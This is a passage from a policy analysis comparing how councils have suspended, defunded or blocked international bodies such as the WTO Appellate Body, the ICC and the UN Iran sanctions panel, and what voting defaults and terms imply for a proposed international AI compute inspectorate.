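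Some of the American objections were about procedure. WTO rules give the Appellate Body at most 90 days for an appeal, and it often took longer without asking the parties. Its own working procedures also let members finish appeals after their terms had expired, but the United States thought governments should decide whether to allow this. The United States also complained that the judges reviewed questions of fact, ruled on issues they did not need to decide to resolve the dispute, and treated their earlier rulings as binding precedent.

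These complaints reflected a dispute over the substance of the rulings. The United States argued that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments never agreed to, especially limits on duties against unfairly cheap imports. American officials calculated some of these duties by ignoring sales at fair prices, a method known as zeroing, which tends to raise the duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, although the United States insisted that the treaty allowed it.

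The complaint that the judges missed their 90-day deadline was correct, and other governments shared some of the other American complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the deadline, restricted judges' work after their terms expired and confirmed that rulings were not binding precedent. The United States rejected it. American officials argued that the judges had already ignored clear rules, so repeating those rules would change little until members understood why. This is a reasonable worry, but the United States did not propose a text of its own that would have ended its block on appointments, so it is hard to see the block as mainly a way to negotiate repairs.

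Governments had only weak alternatives for correcting the judges. Three-quarters of WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation of the rules, but they have never done so, because the WTO almost always works by consensus. A government that thought the judges were rewriting the treaty therefore could do little except block appointments. An AI agreement that protects an inspectorate's findings from every political correction could give governments the same incentive to block appointments. A narrow power for a large majority of governments to overturn a finding might make them less inclined to attack the whole body.

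### What happens to appeals now

A panel ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. Because the United States disabled the appeal stage, nobody can hear appeals, and any government that loses before a panel can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this itself in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Indonesia and India have done it too.

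In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets disputing parties agree to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and the winner can enforce the award through normal WTO procedures. More than 50 of the WTO's 166 members take part, counting EU states separately. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

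The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement works well for the governments that joined it, and its arbitrators had decided two appeals by the end of July 2025. But it binds only its participants, and the United States and India have stayed out. Participants in an AI agreement could likewise set up a replacement inspectorate for one another, but it could not enter the largest data centres if the government that disabled the original body owned them.

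In 2026 the Appellate Body's seats were still empty. President Biden's administration had continued the block, and by 2024 some 130 WTO members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States rejected it month after month. Some trade lawyers have suggested that members could make the appointments by majority vote in another WTO organ, but governments have not tried this. The block may also be unlawful, because WTO rules require that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise". If a member challenged the block and won, however, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

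### Keeping posts filled and money available

The simplest protection against an empty seat is to keep its holder in place until a successor arrives, as the Statute of the International Court of Justice does for its judges. If the WTO treaty had contained this rule, the United States could have delayed new appointments but could not have stopped appeals. The rule should be in the treaty itself. The Appellate Body had a narrower practice of letting members finish pending appeals, and the United States attacked it because it rested on the Body's own procedures.

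With an automatic extension, a government that likes the current Director-General could veto every successor and keep the incumbent in office for years. The extension therefore needs a limit, perhaps a year, after which the council would choose a successor by majority vote from a list of qualified candidates.

Someone also has to take over if the head resigns or dies. The OPCW's deputy, John Gee of Australia, ran the organisation for three months after Bustani's dismissal. But when the WTO's Director-General left early, in August 2020, members could not agree on which of his four deputies should act for him. The United States then opposed the leading candidate to succeed him, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, and dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden's election, as the Third World Network recounts. She took office in March 2021, six months after the post fell vacant. A rule naming one deputy in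 advance would have avoided the dispute over an acting head.

An inspection body also needs a default budget that applies when members cannot agree on a new one. In late 2019 the United States accepted the WTO's next budget only after other members agreed to a deep cut in spending on the Appellate Body. If the previous year's budget had continued automatically, a refusal to agree would have left that spending unchanged. A default budget removes the advantage of blocking a new one, though rising costs would slowly reduce what it could buy.

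The threat to the OPCW in 2002 was that cash would be withheld from a budget governments had already approved, so only a reserve could have covered the gap. Without American payments, the OPCW would have needed €6 million for the rest of that year, or €12 million for a full year. The Convention takes away the vote of a state that falls two full years behind on its contributions, but a large contributor can do serious damage before then. An AI inspectorate with two main funders would need a much larger reserve, since losing either could remove half its income.

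## Rules that make it hard to stop an independent body: the International Criminal Court and the Iran nuclear deal

Russia ended the UN's Syrian investigation by vetoing its renewal, and the United States left the WTO's Appellate Body without members by blocking every appointment. Two rules involving the UN Security Council instead require governments to agree to stop a process, which otherwise continues. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a veto can block an attempt to pause a prosecution, and under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a veto could block an attempt to stop UN sanctions from returning.

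### From permission to deferral

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted a statute for it in 1994. Article 23 of that draft barred new prosecutions arising from any situation that the Security Council was treating as a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, "unless the Security Council otherwise decides". A charge of aggression also required the Council to find first that a state had committed aggression.

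Any permanent member could therefore have stopped such a prosecution by vetoing permission for it. The United States, France, China and Russia supported the draft. Many other governments objected that it would let five countries shield their own officials and those of their allies. In 1997 Singapore proposed that a case go ahead unless the Council asked the court to wait, a compromise that Britain later supported.

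This became Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which governments adopted in July 1998. Public.Law's *Rome Statute* bars the court from starting or continuing an investigation or prosecution "for a period of 12 months" after the Council requests a deferral. The request must be in a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace. The Council may renew the request "under the same conditions", so each renewal also needs nine votes and no veto. Article 16 doesn't limit the number of renewals.

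Suppose the court is investigating a Russian ally over a war that the Council is already dealing with. Under the 1994 draft, Russia could have ended the case on its own. Under Article 16, Russia needs eight other votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France or China.

The reversal also has a drawback. If the other fourteen members wanted a deferral because an arrest warrant was about to wreck a ceasefire, France alone could block it. *The Security Council and the International Criminal Court* (2014) points out that Article 16 of the Rome Statute does not define when the Council should grant a deferral. The voting rule is therefore almost the only safeguard against abuse.

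In 2010, governments agreed on another default for aggression, under which the Council can no longer stop a case by doing nothing. When the prosecutor wants to investigate, the Council first has six months to make a finding of aggression. If it makes none, the prosecutor may go ahead with the approval of the court's pre-trial judges, unless the Council defers the case under Article 16.

### The exemption for peacekeepers, 2002 to 2004

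The Rome Statute came into force on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined, but the court can try foreigners for crimes committed in a member state, so American troops abroad could in principle face prosecution. On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia, which 13 Security Council members supported, and threatened to veto the renewal of other peacekeeping missions.

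On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the court not to pursue cases for 12 months against people serving in UN-authorised operations if their countries had not joined the Statute. The Council renewed the Bosnian mission the same day. The United States had used its veto over the mission's renewal to get the votes it needed from other governments to restrain the court. A reversed vote offers little protection against this kind of bargaining.

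In June 2003 the Council renewed the exemption in Resolution 1487 by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. The United States sought a third year in 2004, soon after photographs had shown American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Secretary-General Kofi Annan publicly opposed the renewal. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft on 23 June, so the exemption lapsed a week later without a vote or a veto.

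The time limit mattered as much as the reversed vote. If the Council had granted the 2002 exemption without an end date, opponents would have needed nine votes to lift it, and the United States could have vetoed the attempt. The exemption might well have lasted for decades, as the 1976 suspension of the European nuclear inspectorate did.

### Did the 2002 resolution stretch Article 16?

Canada and several other governments argued that Resolution 1422 misused Article 16, which in their view lets the Council pause a particular case that would interfere with its efforts to restore peace. The resolution exempted a whole class of people before any case against them existed. The Council normally bases a Chapter VII resolution on a finding of a threat to the peace, but it had not found that prosecuting peacekeepers would pose one. It also said it intended to renew the request every July for as long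 as necessary, which made a temporary measure look permanent.

Supporters could point out that Article 16 covers investigations the court has not yet "commenced", so the Council can act in advance, and that nothing in the article requires it to name a case. They also argued that governments would stop sending peacekeepers if the court might prosecute those peacekeepers, and that this would endanger the peace.

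The textual reply is somewhat persuasive, but the second argument is weak, because the immediate danger to peacekeeping in 2002 was the American veto. The 12-month limit also suggests that the drafters had particular situations in mind. It makes sense to reconsider a deferral after a year when it concerns a ceasefire or a round of talks, which can change a lot in that time, but the reasons for exempting every peacekeeper from a non-member state hardly change from year to year. The judges never ruled on the question, because no case covered by the exemption reached them.

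An AI inspectorate could face the same dispute. If a clause lets a council "suspend inspections" for six months, the council could use it to exempt every military data centre in advance and renew the exemption twice a year, even though the clause might seem to cover only an emergency at one data centre.

### Kenya asks for a deferral, 2013

The court charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over the violence that killed more than a thousand people after Kenya's election in December 2007. Both men denied the charges. In March 2013 Kenyans elected them president and deputy president. That September gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at a shopping centre in Nairobi. Kenya and the African Union then asked the Security Council to defer both cases for a year, arguing that the two leaders could not fight terrorism while on trial in The Hague.

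On 15 November seven members voted for the deferral, including Russia and China. Eight abstained, including the United States, Britain and France, and none voted against. The draft was two votes short, so the cases continued. As in the OPCW Executive Council's vote on Bustani, abstentions had the same effect as votes against. Several governments that abstained said the court's member states could deal with Kenya's concerns. Later that month those states changed the rules so that judges could excuse senior officials from attending much of their trials.

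Both prosecutions collapsed even though the Council did not vote to suspend them. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, saying she lacked evidence and Kenya's government had not cooperated properly. Judges ended Ruto's trial in April 2016, after several witnesses withdrew or changed their accounts. Article 16 kept the Council from stopping the cases, but it did not help the court obtain documents or protect witnesses in a country run by the accused.

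The African Union had also asked unsuccessfully for a deferral for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. It later proposed that if the Council failed to act on a request within six months, the UN General Assembly could decide it instead. That would have given governments a second route to a deferral that no single country could veto, but the court's members did not adopt the proposal.

### How the Iran deal reversed a vote on sanctions

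Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of them imposing or tightening sanctions. Iran's partners in the July 2015 deal were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The United States and its European allies faced the risk that, if the Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China would veto a resolution to restore them.

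The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief instead of whether to renew sanctions. The Council unanimously adopted this procedure, which became known as "snapback", on 20 July 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Under the deal, a complaint first went to a Joint Commission of the participants, which had 15 days to consider it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both could then consider it for another 15 days. The commission had up to five more days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. A participant that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The table lists the next steps under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), alongside what happened in 2025.

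| Time | Rule | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A participant notifies the Council | Britain, France and Germany do so on 28 August |
| After 10 days | If no member has proposed continuing the relief, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, holding the presidency, presents a draft on 8 September |
| Within 30 days | The Council votes on continuing the relief | The draft fails on 19 September |
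| End of day 30 | The old sanctions return unless the Council has voted to continue the relief or "decides otherwise" | The sanctions return on the evening of 27 September, New York time |

Any permanent member could veto the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could each restore sanctions by complaining and then vetoing the draft. Germany could complain too, but sanctions would return only if a permanent member vetoed the draft or it received fewer than nine votes. The state that complained could stop the process by telling the Council that the problem was resolved. If sanctions returned, companies could still complete contracts already signed, provided the work complied with the deal and the resolutions.

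Resolution 2231 also set a default in Iran's favour. If the Joint Commission recommended letting Iran buy certain nuclear equipment, the purchase went ahead unless the Security Council voted to reject it within five working days, so a permanent member could protect the sale by vetoing the rejection.

### Used without effect in 2020, and with effect in 2025

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to use its snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions in August 2020. It argued that it could do so because Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members rejected this argument. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but the Council presidency put no draft resolution to a vote and the UN did not re-establish the bodies that had overseen the sanctions. Even an automatic procedure depends on agreement that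 it has been validly started.

In 2025 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) were unquestionably still participants in the nuclear deal. The E3 (2025) told the Security Council that Iran had kept fewer and fewer of its commitments since 2019, and had built up highly enriched uranium without a credible civilian reason. They offered to support extending Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations.

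On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without a veto. Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution by six months to give diplomacy more time. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that this proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September.

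The procedure still decided the outcome, because the reversed vote meant Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block sanctions. If the E3 had needed a resolution to impose sanctions, the nine governments on their side would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China would surely have vetoed it.

The E3 probably hurried because their power to restore sanctions was about to expire. It was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Iran had just signed a new arrangement with IAEA inspectors, and a later expiry date would have let the E3 test it before deciding whether to use the power.

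### The Russian and Chinese objections

In *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, Dmitry Polyanskiy (2025) set out Russia's legal case before the E3 acted. He mainly argued that the E3 had to complete the dispute process first. The E3 relied on their January 2020 complaint to the Joint Commission. Russia replied that the commission had never agreed to start the process, and that the participants had never settled when the time limit started or which days counted toward it.

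Britain answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification by a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. The resolution only "encourages" participants to use the dispute process, which supports the British reading. But the deal also says the notification should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust that process. Russia could therefore reasonably argue that the E3 should have tried to exhaust it. Its argument that the commission had to agree was weak, because Iran, Russia and China all had seats on the commission, and requiring consensus would have given them back the veto that the procedure was meant to avoid.

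Russia also argued that the E3 had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023, and that a party in breach cannot claim rights under the same agreement. China blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis. These are fair political criticisms, since Iran had received much less sanctions relief than it was promised. But Resolution 2231 does not require a complainant to have complied with the deal, and such a condition would have created another dispute that nobody had authority to settle.

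Russia also objected that Resolution 2231 has no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time. The Council can lift them by an ordinary resolution, but the United States, Britain or France can veto it. Iraq had faced the same problem with the ban on its oil.

After the September votes, Russia's ambassador said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran argued that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. The E3 (2025) replied that they had followed the procedure "to the letter". By its terms, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned, so the expiry argument succeeds only if the E3's notification was invalid. No court has ruled on whether it was.

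### The sanctions returned, but the monitors did not

The restored resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Before the sanctions returned, analysts warned that Russia and China might obstruct both bodies, according to Security Council Report (2025), and the two countries later did so. By September 2026 the Council had not agreed on a chair for the committee, so it could not do any work. Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

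The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the committee has no fixed term but the panel does. Resolution 2231 gave the panel little protection. The Council ended seven earlier resolutions in 2015 but arranged for only six to return. The one left out contained the panel's latest renewal, so the panel apparently came back with only the one-year term the Council gave it in 2010.

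On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed keeping the Iran sanctions monitoring panel for another year. Eleven Council members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* notes that the Council had never approved any members for the panel, so Russia and China closed a body that had never started work. Britain insisted that the sanctions remained binding on every UN member. Two weeks later, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that Washington wanted a replacement.

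Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because procedural decisions need nine votes and no member can veto them. When they objected to a meeting on 27 October, the Council approved the agenda by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

The next table shows how three of these votes would have turned out under the opposite default if each government had still wanted the same outcome.

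| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Actual result | Result under the opposite default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer the Kenyan cases, 2013 | 7 | 0 | 8 | The cases continue | The cases stop |
| Continue sanctions relief for Iran, 2025 | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return | Sanctions stay off |
| Renew the Iran panel, 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | The panel ends | The panel continues |

Under the opposite default, the Kenya cases would have needed the Council's permission. Even if all eight governments that abstained had voted to give it, they would have been one vote short, and Russia or China could have vetoed permission anyway. The 1994 draft would not have required permission for these cases, because the Council was not treating Kenya as a threat to the peace. Closing the panel under the opposite default would have required nine votes, and at most four governments might have agreed.

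In 2015 the negotiators protected the sanctions with a reversed vote but left the UN investigators who monitor them on an ordinary fixed term. Governments that support the sanctions can still enforce them, but they have no UN investigators to find out who is breaking them. Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and no voting rule can make them apply the sanctions at home.

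### What a renewable suspension could borrow

The court and the sanctions are both imperfect models for inspectors. A prosecutor usually investigates crimes that have already happened, and although witnesses may forget or disappear during a 12-month deferral, the crime does not change. An AI inspectorate checks conduct that continues while the inspectors are away. By MIRI's figures, a thousand H100 chips could complete about thirty training runs at the November draft's limit in 12 months, so a suspension of inspectors would have to be much shorter. Article 16 also has no rule on preserving evidence during a deferral, and inspectors who return to missing records and broken seals may never learn what happened.

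The Security Council also has less control over the court than an AI council would have over its inspectorate. It cannot appoint the judges, approve the court's ordinary budget or close the court. Governments that dislike a case can still apply pressure in other ways. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges over cases involving Israel and American personnel.

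Even with these limits, Article 16 offers a useful way to end a suspension. The council must vote to suspend work and vote again to extend the suspension, and the work resumes if the second vote fails. If the council consisted of the United States and China, each with a veto, both would have to agree to halt inspections, and either could restart them by refusing to renew the halt. The peacekeeper exemption shows that a suspension can end even when a very powerful government wants it renewed, though that one ended only after two years and a scandal.

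The Iran procedure is less like an inspection because it restores sanctions, which other governments can apply in their own ports and banks without Iran's help. If a council restored inspectors' legal right to enter a data centre, guards could still turn them away. Restoring a penalty may also make access harder. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping the deal. A year after sanctions returned, inspectors still had minimal access to Iran, though war was also a large part of the reason.

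The most distinctive feature of the Iran deal's rule is that one government's complaint starts the process. A similar rule for suspensions would let any member bring inspectors back by objecting, without waiting for the suspension to expire. This would help if a council had halted inspections to protect a member that was cheating. But if the inspectors really were passing secrets to one member, that member could send them back before anyone had investigated the leak. A short fixed suspension at least leaves time for an inquiry.

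## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A single government could restore sanctions under the Iran deal or leave the WTO's appeals court without judges under that organization's rules. To make such different rules easier to compare, the table shows who decides, by what vote, and what happens if they cannot agree, for each existing body and for MIRI's two drafts.

| Body and decision | Legal basis | Who can override, and by what vote | Default outcome | Vote of the accused state | Use |
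|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European nuclear inspectorate: suspension | General clause in a treaty | Steering Committee, unanimously | Inspections continue | Counts, except on penalties | Suspended in 1976 |
| IAEA: finding of non-compliance | Treaty | Board of Governors, by majority of those voting | No finding, but inspections continue | Counts if it has a seat | Findings against North Korea (1993) and Iran (2025), among others |
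| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC: closure | Security Council resolutions with no end date | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | The body continues | Counts, including a veto | Replaced in 1999, closed in 2007 |
| Syrian investigation, North Korea and Iran panels: renewal | Security Council resolutions with a fixed term | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | The body closes | Counts, including a veto | Vetoes in 2017, 2024 and 2026 |
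| Chemical weapons challenge inspection: blocking it | Treaty | OPCW Executive Council, 31 of 41 members | The inspection goes ahead | Does not count | No known request |
| Test ban inspection: approving it | Treaty, not in force | Executive Council, 30 of 51 members | No inspection | Probably does not count | None |
| OPCW Director-General: dismissal | General clause in a treaty | Conference, two-thirds of those voting | The head stays | Counts | Dismissal in 2002, which a tribunal found unlawful |
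| WTO Appellate Body: appointments | Treaty | All members, by consensus | The seat stays empty | Counts | No new appeals heard since December 2019 |
| International Criminal Court: deferral | Treaty | Security Council, nine of 15 members, with no veto | The case continues | Counts if it has a seat | Exemptions in 2002 and 2003, a refusal in 2013 |
| UN sanctions on Iran: continued relief | Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Sanctions return | Counts if it has a seat | Sanctions returned in 2025 |
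| MIRI's September draft: challenge inspection | Draft treaty | Executive Council, eight of 15 members | No inspection | Counts | Draft only |
| MIRI's November draft: challenge inspection | Draft agreement | The United States and China together | No inspection | Counts, as a veto | Draft only |

In three of these cases, governments used general or ordinary powers, rather than a clause written for the purpose, to suspend the European inspectorate, dismiss José Bustani from the OPCW and leave the Appellate Body without members.

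Very few rules stop an accused state from voting on its own case. This made little difference for Iraq and Iran, which had no seat on the Security Council when it voted on them, but it mattered a great deal when the North Korea panel investigated Russian arms purchases, because Russia could vote on the panel's future.

Scher and colleagues write that the council in their November draft "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's Board. The resemblance is slight because no member of that Board has a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published the following May, still has a council of the United States and China that acts by unanimous consensus.

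### How many governments it takes

The next table gives the smallest number of governments that can stop the work under each rule and the smallest number that can keep it going. It assumes that every member votes unless otherwise noted.

| Decision | Fewest that can stop the work | Fewest that can keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the European inspectorate | Every member | 1 |
| Make an IAEA finding of non-compliance | 18 | 18 |
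| Pass the IAEA budget in the Board | 12 | 24 |
| Close UNMOVIC | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member |
| Renew the Syrian, North Korean or Iranian body | 1 permanent member | 9, with no permanent member against |
| Block a chemical weapons inspection | 31 | 11 |
| Approve a test ban inspection | 22 | 30 |
| Dismiss the OPCW's head (145 members) | 97 | 49 |
| Fill a seat on the WTO Appellate Body | 1 | Every member |
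| Defer a case at the International Criminal Court | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member |
| Restore UN sanctions on Iran after a complaint | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member |
| September draft: approve a challenge inspection | 6, by staying away | 8, if 10 attend |
| September draft: recall the Director-General | 10 | 6 |
| September draft: abolish the agency | Every party | 1 party |
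| November draft: approve a challenge inspection | 1 | 2 |
| November draft: pass a budget | 1 | 2 |
| November draft: abolish the technical body | 2 | 1 |

If 31 of 41 members must agree to block an inspection, any 11 can let it proceed by withholding their agreement. If 30 of 51 must agree to start one, any 22 can prevent it. Without vetoes or quorum rules, the number needed to act and the number able to prevent action always add up to one more than the membership. Drafters who make a body harder to stop therefore also make it harder to close when it should be closed.

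Turnout can change these numbers considerably. In 2002, for example, 48 votes were enough to dismiss the OPCW's head. The September draft's weak point is its quorum, because the five permanent members of the Security Council and one elected member could stop all council business by staying away. Under MIRI's *Article III*, half the elected seats are filled each year, so the permanent five would have regular chances to find a sixth member to join them.

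No single government could close UNMOVIC after 2003, or the technical body in the November draft, but one government could leave either with little to do. A rule that protects an inspectorate from closure therefore also needs rules on access, money and appointments, or the inspectorate may continue to exist without carrying out any inspections.

Adding members to a council that decides by consensus makes this worse. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to the budget in any year, independently of the others. A council of two would pass the budget in 81 per cent of years, and a council of five in 59 per cent. In practice, objections are not independent because allies tend to object together, but every new member with a veto still adds some risk.

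### Three explanations for which bodies survived

One explanation is that some bodies close unless governments vote to continue them. The Syrian investigation, the Appellate Body and the panels on North Korea and Iran all needed a vote to continue, which one government could block, and eventually one did. This default lets any government with a veto end a body, but in most years none of them wanted to. The Security Council renewed the North Korea panel unanimously for 14 years under the same rule, and the Syrian investigation once.

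Whether a treaty names the body may also help explain which bodies survived. The Security Council created UNSCOM, UNMOVIC, the Syrian investigation and the two panels by its own decisions, and all five have closed. The IAEA, the OPCW and the International Criminal Court were created by treaties and still work. This is weaker evidence for putting the inspectorate in the treaty than it looks, because the five closed bodies also had narrow tasks and answered to the same council, where five governments have vetoes. In addition, the Appellate Body and the European nuclear inspectorate stopped working even though treaties still named them.

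Some bodies that were not established by treaty have done well. The OPCW's team for identifying those responsible for chemical attacks exists because of a 2018 vote by the organisation's Conference. The European Nuclear Energy Agency, created by a council decision in 1957, outlasted the inspectorate that governments established by convention on the same day. Naming a body in a treaty mainly protects it from formal abolition, but governments could usually stop a body's work without abolishing it.

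The remaining explanation is that a body risks being blocked or shut down when a powerful state expects it to report something damaging. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Syrian investigation and the North Korea panel, and the United States blocked appointments to the WTO Appellate Body after losing cases there, which both fit this explanation. The Iran case may fit too, since a panel might well have reported on Russian and Chinese trade.

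This explanation can easily become circular, because we often infer that a government feared a report from the fact that it tried to prevent one. The evidence is best for the North Korea panel, which had announced the investigation before the vote. The Syrian renewal of 2016 fits the explanation badly, because Russia voted for it after three findings against Syria. Perhaps the concessions in the text were enough for Russia, or perhaps the chlorine attacks seemed less damaging than the later sarin attack.

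The default and the expected finding explain more together than separately.

| | A powerful state expects damaging findings | No powerful state does |
|---|---|---|
| One state can stop the body | Syrian investigation (2017), Appellate Body, North Korea panel (2024), Iran panel: all stopped | North Korea panel before 2024: renewed every year |
| Stopping it takes many states | OPCW's attribution team: survived Russian opposition | European inspectorate and UNMOVIC: stopped by agreement |

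The bodies in the bottom right corner ended because governments no longer thought they needed them, which is roughly how an override is supposed to work. Bustani is the clearest exception to the pattern in the bottom left. The United States assembled the two-thirds majority needed to remove him, and its contribution to the budget added to the pressure. A high threshold protects an inspectorate only if the other governments can resist that pressure.

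None of the three explanations accounts for Iraq, North Korea and Iran, where inspectors lost access although their legal mandates continued. A body that has to enter a country's territory needs a favourable voting rule, but that rule is far from enough.

### The limits of a small set of cases

A dozen rules are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not a random sample. They are well known largely because governments fought over them. The set omits inspectorates that worked quietly for decades and those that governments discussed but never created, so it probably overstates how often councils interfere.

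The cases also overlap, since several involve the same Security Council, and Russia cast a veto against all three of the fixed-term bodies that ended. Their endings may reflect Russian foreign policy since its break with the West as much as the effect of fixed terms. With different permanent members, or the same ones in a calmer decade, fixed-term bodies could have had a much better record.

Bilateral arms control is the most serious omission. Scher and colleagues draw on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's compliance without an independent inspectorate. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I. Two rivals with equal power to obstruct each other can evidently cooperate on inspections for some time, because each loses its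 own access if it shuts the other out. These treaties are the best precedent for MIRI's two-member council, but they support the draft's mutual inspections more than its veto over a shared technical body, because they had no such body.

### Why governments delegate

Many political scientists who study how governments relate to international bodies use principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent and then has to make sure that the agent does it. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. On this definition, some power to end an inspectorate's mandate is a normal part of creating the inspectorate.

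But they also specify that a principal must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. The Security Council as a whole gave the North Korea panel its authority, which Russia could not have done alone. A veto over renewal, however, lets a single member end that authority. Principal-agent theory therefore supports collective control of an inspectorate much better than it supports separate control by each member.

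Hawkins and colleagues call an agent's unwanted independent action "slack". An agent may do too little work or move policy towards its own preferences, and the United States accused the Appellate Body of the latter. They distinguish discretion, which the principal deliberately grants, from autonomy, which is the room for independent action that remains after all the principal's controls. Their example is the inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but had little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

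They also expect governments to delegate less when their interests differ more, or when the voting rules do not match the distribution of power. MIRI's move from a 15-member council to one with only the United States and China is consistent with this. The smaller council may make the two governments more willing to join, but it may not make them more willing to let the body do its work.

Governments sometimes delegate for efficiency, to use an expert's time and knowledge, and then they want an agent who follows instructions. Giandomenico Majone's work on European regulation identifies another reason to delegate, which is to make a promise credible, and in that case easy control is a defect. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break the promise before an election, so it hands interest rates to a central bank that it cannot easily overrule. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions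 and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, Majone (2001) argues that such institutions should rest on a fiduciary principle. They would then resemble trustees, who must serve the purpose of a trust even when the person who set it up changes their mind.

An AI inspectorate would both write technical standards for measuring computation and report on whether rival states have kept their promises. Majone's distinction between efficiency and credibility suggests giving a council more control over the standards than over the reports. The standards are mostly a matter of efficiency, and a council can reasonably reverse a bad one. The reports have to be credible, and a report that a rival has kept its promise is worth little if the rival could have changed it.

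Even so, legislators do seem to constrain trustees. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation to test Majone's two reasons for delegating powers to the European Commission, credibility and efficiency. To his surprise, legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility. Courts can enforce such constraints on the Commission, but an AI inspectorate might not be subject to courts with that power, so the result transfers only loosely.

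Independence is hard to measure. *The Independence of International Organizations* (Haftel and Thompson, 2006) lists design features that make a body independent and applies rules for coding them to regional economic organisations. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder) measures the related quality of authority by coding more than 200 bodies in 34 organisations from 1920 to 2013. Both measures rely on formal design. They can show that the WTO gave its appeal judges strong powers, but a researcher also has to check whether the judges' seats are filled.

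### How long treaties and organisations last

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* finds that the typical agreement in a random sample of international agreements has a limited duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), explains limited terms as a form of insurance. Governments choose a limited term more often when they are uncertain about the future and averse to risk, and less often when such a term is burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing laws and institutions also influence the choice.

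A limited term may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. Difficult subjects might lead to both long talks and permanent agreements, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. AI is an uncertain subject and governments are in a hurry, so this research suggests that they will want an expiry date. But the research covers whole agreements, and an agreement that expires after ten years need not put its inspectors up for renewal every year.

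International organisations seldom end because their founding treaties expire. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, about half of these within 20 years of their founding. Of the 218, new organisations replaced 61, governments dissolved 58, 48 fell into disuse, and four ended because their treaties expired.

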